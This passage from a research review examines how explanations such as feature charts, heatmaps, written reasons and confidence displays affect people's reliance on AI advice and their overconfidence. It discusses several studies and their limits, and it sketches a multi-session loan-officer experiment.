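That result depends on the trend across all 14 biographies. The researchers also sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard, and compared how much the AI's advice had increased wrong answers with and without highlights. The difference wasn't significant at any level of difficulty. Even on the easiest biographies, wrong advice led people to more wrong answers whether or not they saw highlights.

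The mazes and biographies were difficult in different ways. A large maze takes more work, but it has one right exit, and anyone can check a path once it's on the screen. A difficult biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it could describe either a professor or a physician, and the reader can't tell which is right from the highlighted words. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues conclude that people can use this kind of explanation to catch an error only when they could easily have answered the question themselves.

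That could still be useful to someone making many simple decisions, such as obvious cases in content moderation, who might otherwise miss the AI's mistakes. Loan applications are more like the difficult biographies, since a sensible officer could often decide either way.

### Heatmaps that show people where to look

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which experts also did better with explanations. In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards. In 2024, 113 radiologists in the United States each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heatmap.

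Balanced accuracy rose with heatmaps from 88.6% to 96.3% in the factory and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists, and neither group needed more time. For the factory, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards that workers approved and the share of faulty boards that they rejected.

| | Followed right advice, without → with heatmap | Overruled wrong advice, without → with heatmap |
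|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Radiologists | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |

The factory workers accepted more of the right advice and overruled more of the wrong advice. The radiologists also accepted more of the right advice, but they overruled less of the wrong advice, so they may have become more overreliant even though their accuracy rose. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five images in each experiment, so the figures for wrong advice are sensitive to which images those were.

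The factory heatmap marked places where a board seemed to differ from a good one, and workers could compare each marked spot with a picture of a good board to see whether a component was missing. People without factory experience gained almost as much from the heatmaps when they did the same task online (6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the workers), so the ease of the comparison probably mattered more than expertise. On an X-ray, a heatmap shows where the AI suspects a lesion, but a radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow there is one.

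The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment gained only 1.5 points from heatmaps when the model was sound. Senoner and colleagues suggest that those clinicians trusted the AI less because they had also seen advice from biased models. If so, part of a heatmap's benefit depends on people's general trust in the AI, and that trust would also make them more likely to accept its errors. The radiologists' results fit that pattern, but the factory workers' results don't.

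### Written reasons that helped with logic

The largest gain came from written explanations. In a 2026 experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 80 students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that ChatGPT-5's advice was right on six and wrong on four. Each group had 20 students.

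| What students saw | Correct overall | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With the AI's own explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With a probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The last column counts cases in which the student rejected a wrong answer and found the right one. Students who read the AI's own explanations did this far more often than students who saw only its answers. If fluent text simply persuaded people, the students who read explanations should have corrected wrong answers less often.

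Two thirds of the 24-point gain in accuracy came from students accepting more of the AI's right answers. They followed its advice 26.7 points more often on the six questions in ten where it was right, which adds 16 points. They corrected wrong advice 20 points more often on the other four, which adds 8. Students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

The groups were small. The paper also prints the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting wrong advice, so one of the two is probably a mistake. The gap in accuracy is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 27.5% to 47.5% is less certain.

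Similar text explanations didn't help students with visual puzzles. In the follow-up with 100 students, those who read a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Text may help more with logic questions because readers can check the explanation against the question's wording. But the puzzle explanations also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may have been worse.

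Written explanations also led to overreliance in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), in which 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation or none. When the AI was wrong but the explanation contained correct statements, people tended to agree with the AI. They may have checked the statements, found them true, and accepted a conclusion that didn't follow.

### Who gains and who loses

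Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, ran an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The overall change is

$$0.73 \times 6.3 - 0.27 \times 4.9 \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

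With the same two effects, explanations would stop being worthwhile if the AI's accuracy fell below about 44%.

The researchers attribute the pattern to explanations being equally persuasive whether the AI is right or wrong. The largest effects they report were a 12.4-point loss when the AI was wrong, among competent participants who were suitably unsure of themselves, and a 9.9-point overall gain among overconfident novices.

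Part of this difference would arise even if everyone responded to explanations the same way. Suppose that, working alone on the cases the AI gets wrong, a competent student would be right 70% of the time and a novice 20%. By following the AI, the competent student can lose up to 70 percentage points of accuracy on those cases, while the novice can lose only 20. The novice also has more to gain on the cases the AI gets right. But an overconfident novice has to be willing to give up her own answer to gain anything, so her confidence can't have made that impossible.

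The 6.3 and 4.9 points are experimental results. The figures for competent participants and novices warrant more caution because the abstract doesn't specify whether they are averages from the experiment or estimates from a model fitted to it. Khanna and colleagues also calculate, from a welfare analysis rather than the experiment, that showing explanations selectively would generate $2.59 billion a year in healthcare value.

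A gain in accuracy among overconfident novices doesn't show that they became less overconfident, because their confidence may have risen by more.

### Showing how sure the AI is

Designers can show the AI's confidence level, with or without an explanation. If people become overconfident because a tidy chart hides the chance of error, showing that chance should help.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports experiments in which some students saw the AI's probability for every option. On the visual puzzles, these students had the highest accuracy (60.5%) and corrected wrong advice most often (37.5%), but neither result was significantly better than in the other groups with AI help. On the logic questions, their accuracy was about the same as that of students who saw only the AI's answer.

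The model used for the puzzles often spread its probabilities over several options, which gave students a hint that it might be wrong. But the language model used for the logic questions often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Showing people that probability can't alert them to the error, and it could make those who trust the model more confident in the wrong answer.

The researchers also calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart and used the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% that students achieved when they saw the same probabilities. The rule still needs a test with new participants, because the researchers only applied it to answers they had already collected. But the gap suggests that the probabilities contained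 useful information that students didn't fully use.

This fits a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in which people relied on an AI more when it was more certain but did not make better decisions. None of these experiments measured whether the display brought people's confidence in their own decisions closer to their accuracy. The 80% risk the loan officer sees already expresses uncertainty, but it helps her only if about 80% of such applicants default.

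### Answering before seeing the advice

An interface can also prompt people to think about a case before it shows them the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where participants estimated nutritional content from photographs of food. The designs included asking people for their own answer first and making them wait for the AI's. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, these designs reduced overreliance, but people also followed less of the AI's correct advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

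Losing right advice can easily cancel the benefit. Suppose that answering first makes the loan officer follow 10% fewer of the model's wrong recommendations, in percentage points, and 5% fewer of its right ones. If the model is right on 80% of applications, her accuracy changes by

$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 5 = -2 \text{ points}$$

If the model were right half the time, the same changes would raise her accuracy by 2.5 points. A lender also has to consider the extra time and whether officers will tolerate a screen they dislike.

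This reduction suggests that inattention is part of the cause of overreliance. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest this, since showing people the model's calculation was no longer harmful when they priced every apartment first.

Answering first doesn't make feature-importance explanations a useful check, however. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) compared several kinds of explanation in an experiment with 274 people, who all answered before seeing the AI's advice. Feature-based explanations did not detectably improve reliance over advice alone. Explanations that included similar examples seemed to make the AI easier to understand, but people who saw them relied more on its wrong advice.

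The 2026 experiments on car prices and visual puzzles also had everyone answer before seeing the advice. No group saw the advice straight away, so the experiments can't confirm or overturn the 2021 result. But they show that answering first doesn't always prevent overreliance or overconfidence, because people pricing cars still switched from right answers to wrong ones, and the students' confidence still rose after the explanations.

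## What can a single session not show?

A single-session experiment can show that a feature-importance chart changed people's confidence, accuracy or reliance on the AI, if the researchers randomly chose who saw the chart. That finding applies to the people who took part, the cases they judged and the AI that advised them. The experiment can't show whether the effect lasts, whether people get better at reading the charts, or what happens when the decisions are part of someone's job.

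Many weaknesses of these experiments equally affect the group that sees charts and the group that doesn't. If crowd workers are careless, they are careless in both groups, so the comparison stays fair. A weakness distorts the comparison only if it changes how much difference the chart makes.

### A new chart and no results

A loan officer may be impressed by the first SHAP chart she sees, in which case a single session overstates the lasting rise in her confidence. Or she may read the first chart closely but barely glance at the five-hundredth, in which case the session understates how often she will later follow wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues raise this second possibility and suggest studying whether people who use explanations repeatedly gradually stop checking the AI and let it decide.

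Participants in the car-price experiment never learned whether they were right, because the researchers thought feedback would make the effects of the explanations harder to interpret. Without feedback, people whom the chart made overconfident had no chance to correct themselves. The experiment may therefore overstate the lasting effect in jobs where people learn the results of their decisions quickly.

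Loan officers get slow and incomplete feedback, because defaults take time and refused applicants never get the chance to repay. If the chart makes an officer too sure of her refusals, she will see almost no evidence in her own work that they were wrong. A session without feedback may therefore be fairly realistic for her.

### What feedback can change in nine minutes

People can learn quickly when they do see results. In Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), 200 people on Prolific each judged 50 times whether an AI was right. Each time, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They learned whether their judgment was correct immediately after making it. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by working out what the AI's confidence meant. The median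 session took about nine minutes.

The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its stated confidence behaved differently in each.

| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, first ten trials | Correct judgments, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers fitted a model of how participants turned the AI's stated confidence, $c$, into their own estimate, $v$, of the chance that it was right:

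$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is baseline trust in the AI and $w$ is how strongly a person responds to its stated confidence. After each answer, the model adjusts both in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the person's estimate. When the AI states 50%, the last term is zero, so the person's estimate depends only on $b$. In the group whose AI was overconfident, $b$ fell from 0.62 to −1.9, which means the chance these participants gave the AI of being right when it stated 50% fell from 65% to about 13%.

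The reversed signal was much harder to learn. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

Nobody in this experiment saw an explanation or rated their confidence in their own decisions. The signal was also unusually clear, since someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. A chart's plausibility may be a much weaker signal. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applications, 80% of wrong predictions had plausible charts. The model was right on 72% of the applications with plausible charts and 54% of those with odd ones. Only 13% of the charts looked odd, so the officer would need the outcomes of nearly 500 loans to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in accuracy.

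### Errors made for the experiment

Matschak and colleagues designed their AI to be wrong about half the cars. If a loan officer follows 30% of a model's wrong recommendations, she makes 15 bad decisions over 100 loans when the model is wrong on 50 of them, but only three when it is wrong on ten. The experiment therefore exaggerates how many mistakes the advice causes.

A session with many AI errors can, however, understate the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. If the model is rarely wrong, the officer may stop looking for mistakes and follow 60% of its wrong recommendations instead of 30%. Matschak and colleagues acknowledge that the many errors in their study may have made it more obvious that the AI was fallible and lowered people's trust in it, though they saw no clear evidence of this.

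The altered inputs in the car-price experiment produced more obvious errors than the model made on its own. People probably catch obvious errors more often, so the experiment probably understates overreliance. Altered inputs could also make the explanations look more useful than they are, if a strange input produces a strange bar that alerts people to the error. Invented explanations, like the random bars in Daish and colleagues' parole experiment, make explanations look less useful than they are, because nobody can use invented ones to spot wrong advice.

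Some researchers, including Cohen and colleagues, tell participants how accurate the AI is. This gives participants a sensible starting point for their confidence, so the chart has less room to change it. The experiment may therefore understate the chart's effect on officers who don't know their model's record. If the stated accuracy is too high, it could make participants overconfident whether or not they see the chart, and the chart could widen the gap between the two groups by making the figure more believable. This is reasoning rather than a finding, but a researcher could test it by giving the figure to a random half of participants.

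### Low stakes and little experience

Participants took about 14 minutes to price the twelve cars, and nobody lost a sale over a bad answer. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, people followed wrong advice less often when correct answers paid more, so a low-stakes experiment may overstate overreliance. But at work, an officer who fears blame for overruling the model could follow it more, and a low-stakes session would miss that.

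Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and about 45% of the studies used tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on trust, describes evidence that novices rely on AI too much because they don't know enough to detect its errors. Domain experts can use explanations to adjust how trustworthy they think a model is. Experiments with novices may therefore overstate how much loan officers over-rely on AI. But the estate agents in von Zahn and colleagues' experiment were badly overconfident despite their experience.

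### Questions that change behaviour

People who have to rate their confidence after every decision may start to think about reasons for doubt, which could lower overconfidence in both groups and hide an effect of the chart. They may also repeat their previous rating to save time, which would hide an effect too. Asking for a new rating straight after showing the chart can instead exaggerate the effect, because people may guess that their answer is supposed to change. Some of the small rise in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment could have come from repeating the question.

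Participants can also guess from questionnaires what the researchers hope to find. Someone who repeatedly rates how well she understands the AI's recommendations will realise that the explanations matter to the study. She may then read them more closely than she would at work, and if she wants to be helpful, she may give higher ratings for trust and understanding. Asking these questions only after she has made all her decisions prevents them from influencing those decisions, but she may still inflate her ratings.

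### When a stand-in task misleads

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people respond to explanations the same way when they study an AI as when they make decisions with it. They used a simulated AI that judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate, and it was right 75% of the time.

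In one experiment, 183 crowd workers did a proxy task, an artificial stand-in for the real one. The researchers told them each meal's true fat content and asked them to predict the AI's decision. In the other, 102 crowd workers judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them had both advice and explanations. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who had explanations saw both kinds, in separate halves of the session.

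| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: correct guesses about the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Real decisions: trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People making real decisions trusted the ingredient lists more but caught more errors with the photographs, so a designer who relied on their trust ratings would have picked the worse display for catching errors. Accuracy scores from the proxy task would have given the designer no reason to prefer either display. Trust ratings from the proxy task happened to favour the photographs, the reverse of the ratings people gave when making real decisions.

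Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. People have to study the explanation to predict what the AI will decide, but when making their own decision they can skip it and accept the AI's advice. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding. The researchers suspect that people making real decisions accepted the AI's advice to avoid that work, and perhaps considered it more competent because its explanations were harder to understand. They didn't measure how long people looked at the explanations, so they couldn't confirm this.

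They also had 11 people make the real decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the proxy task, and the researchers suggest that talking made the participants think harder about the explanations. A study of 11 people, mostly graduate students, can't establish that. But if it's true, the participants who thought aloud for Chen and colleagues may have examined their LIME charts more carefully than a loan officer would.

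Chromik and colleagues also used a proxy task. They asked participants to predict what a lending model would do, so the results may not carry over to decisions about whom to lend to.

Even a test with real decisions can measure the wrong thing. In the position paper *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations of clinical AI often miss when it is useful to clinicians. They want researchers to look beyond trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. Similarly, a lender might test only how well officers predict default, although the officers mainly use the chart to decide which documents to request.

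### Twelve decisions say little about one person

Suppose that a loan officer judges 12 applications, the same number as there were cars in Matschak and colleagues' experiment. She has a 65% chance of being right on each and always reports 65% confidence, so she is perfectly calibrated. Her measured accuracy still depends on luck, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{12}} \approx 0.138$$

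or about 14 percentage points. There is a 21% chance that she gets six or fewer right and appears at least 15 points overconfident. There is also a 15% chance that she gets ten or more right and appears at least 18 points underconfident. She would have to judge 91 applications to bring the standard error down to 5 points.

Group averages are much more reliable. For a group of 100 officers like her, the standard error of the group's accuracy is about 1.4 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such groups is about 2 points. Real groups vary somewhat more because people differ in skill.

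Buçinca and colleagues report that people who saw explanations made more correct decisions than people who saw only the AI's advice (74% against 68%, p = 0.02). But the test treats 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, when it should allow for differences between people. Only 19 people had advice without explanations, so a few unusually careless participants could account for much of the gap.

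Recruiting more people doesn't make up for using few cases. Suppose a chart's effect on overconfidence varies from one application to another, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If everyone judges the same 12 applications, the average effect, as an estimate for other applications, has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{12}$, or 2.9 points, even with a million participants.

Chance can also make people appear to have learned. If a researcher picks the people who seemed most overconfident in one short session and tests them again a month later, they will probably look better calibrated even if they haven't changed. Bad luck lowered many of their first scores, and they are unlikely to be as unlucky again.

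### Studies that lasted longer

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) recommended measuring trust repeatedly as people gain experience. In 2026, Raees and Papangelis still described changes in reliance over time as underexplored.

In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had people estimate jail times for 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. People trusted and relied on the AI more when it was more accurate. Their reliance didn't decline over the 20 cases, and their trust in the accurate AI rose. Everyone saw either human-like or abstract explanations, so the experiment can't show how explanations affect trust or reliance compared with advice alone.

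Patricia Kahr's 2025 dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks. The experiment varied the AI's performance, how researchers presented it, and the task's uncertainty, but not the explanations. Across the dissertation's studies, some early experiences anchored people's behaviour and led to temporary overreliance or underreliance. People also became more tolerant of an AI's errors as they grew familiar with it, which wasn't always appropriate. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts about their long-term work with an AI planning system.

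Other work suggests that a short session can miss changes in reliance. Zelun Tony Zhang reports in a doctoral thesis that people were especially prone to overrely on the AI when decisions were hard and after repeated interactions with it, and that common feature-based explanations didn't effectively reduce this overreliance. *X-ToM* (2019) measured eight people's reliance on an AI that explained itself after every session. Reliance on one of the AI's inference processes improved significantly only after 2.5 sessions, and reliance on two others only after 4.5. Eight people are too few to say how common this is.

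Field studies are less artificial than lab experiments. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed 51 gig drivers as they used an AI tool that recommended work schedules. The study tested how showing uncertainty in more or less detail affected the drivers' trust in the tool and their willingness to rely on it, but it didn't test feature-importance explanations.

A search for multi-session and field studies of explanations found mainly studies of trust and reliance. None measured overconfidence, although one that does may exist. The job-centre study by Wan and colleagues probably comes closest because it ran for about nine months, but overconfidence can't be calculated from its five-point confidence ratings.

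### An experiment that would test persistence

A researcher could randomly assign 560 loan officers to eight groups of 70, one for each combination of three choices: a SHAP chart or only the prediction, a sound or flawed model, and feedback or none.

The flawed model would penalise applicants from one branch because of a dishonest broker who has since left, as in the earlier example. The researcher would adjust both models until each was right on about 75% of loans drawn at random. Both models would fail without altered inputs, and any difference between the two would come from the kind of error, not the number.

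Officers would judge 50 different past loans in each of four sessions, held in weeks 1, 2, 6 and 12. They would see the file, the prediction and any chart together, as they do at work. For each loan, they would choose whether to approve it and state the probability, from 50% to 100%, that their decision was correct. Their bonus would depend on their Brier score. The feedback groups would begin each later session by learning which loans from the previous session had defaulted.

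Two extra groups, one with charts and one without, would make the same decisions without rating their confidence. Comparing their choices with everyone else's would show whether rating confidence changes behaviour. Participants would answer questionnaires about trust and understanding only at the end of the last session.

If officers' true overconfidence has a standard deviation of 15 points, luck over 50 loans raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 16. With 70 officers in each group, the researcher would have about an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point effect of the chart in any one session. The researcher would need to recruit extra officers to allow for dropouts, and check whether more people quit the groups with charts than the groups without them.

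Week 1 would work like an ordinary single-session study, because participants wouldn't have had feedback yet. The later sessions would show whether and how the effect changed.

| Extra overconfidence with charts, week 1 | Week 12, no feedback | Week 12, feedback | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 8 points | 8 points | The effect lasts even when people see outcomes |
| 8 points | 8 points | 0 | The effect lasts unless people see outcomes |
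| 8 points | 0 | 0 | The effect wears off with familiarity |
| 0 | 8 points | 8 points | The effect builds up with use |

Halfway through the last session, the researcher would remove the charts. If officers who had used them were still more overconfident than officers who never had, the charts would have changed how they judge loans in general. The researcher would also compare the charts' effect with each of the two models, because a long bar for the branch could help officers notice the flawed model's fault. Charts might lower overconfidence with that model and raise it with the sound one, so an average over both could show no effect.

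The experiment would still differ from real lending. Lenders know outcomes only for the loans they approved, so the past loans would leave out the applicants they refused. To include some of these applicants, a lender would have to approve a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse, and accept the losses.
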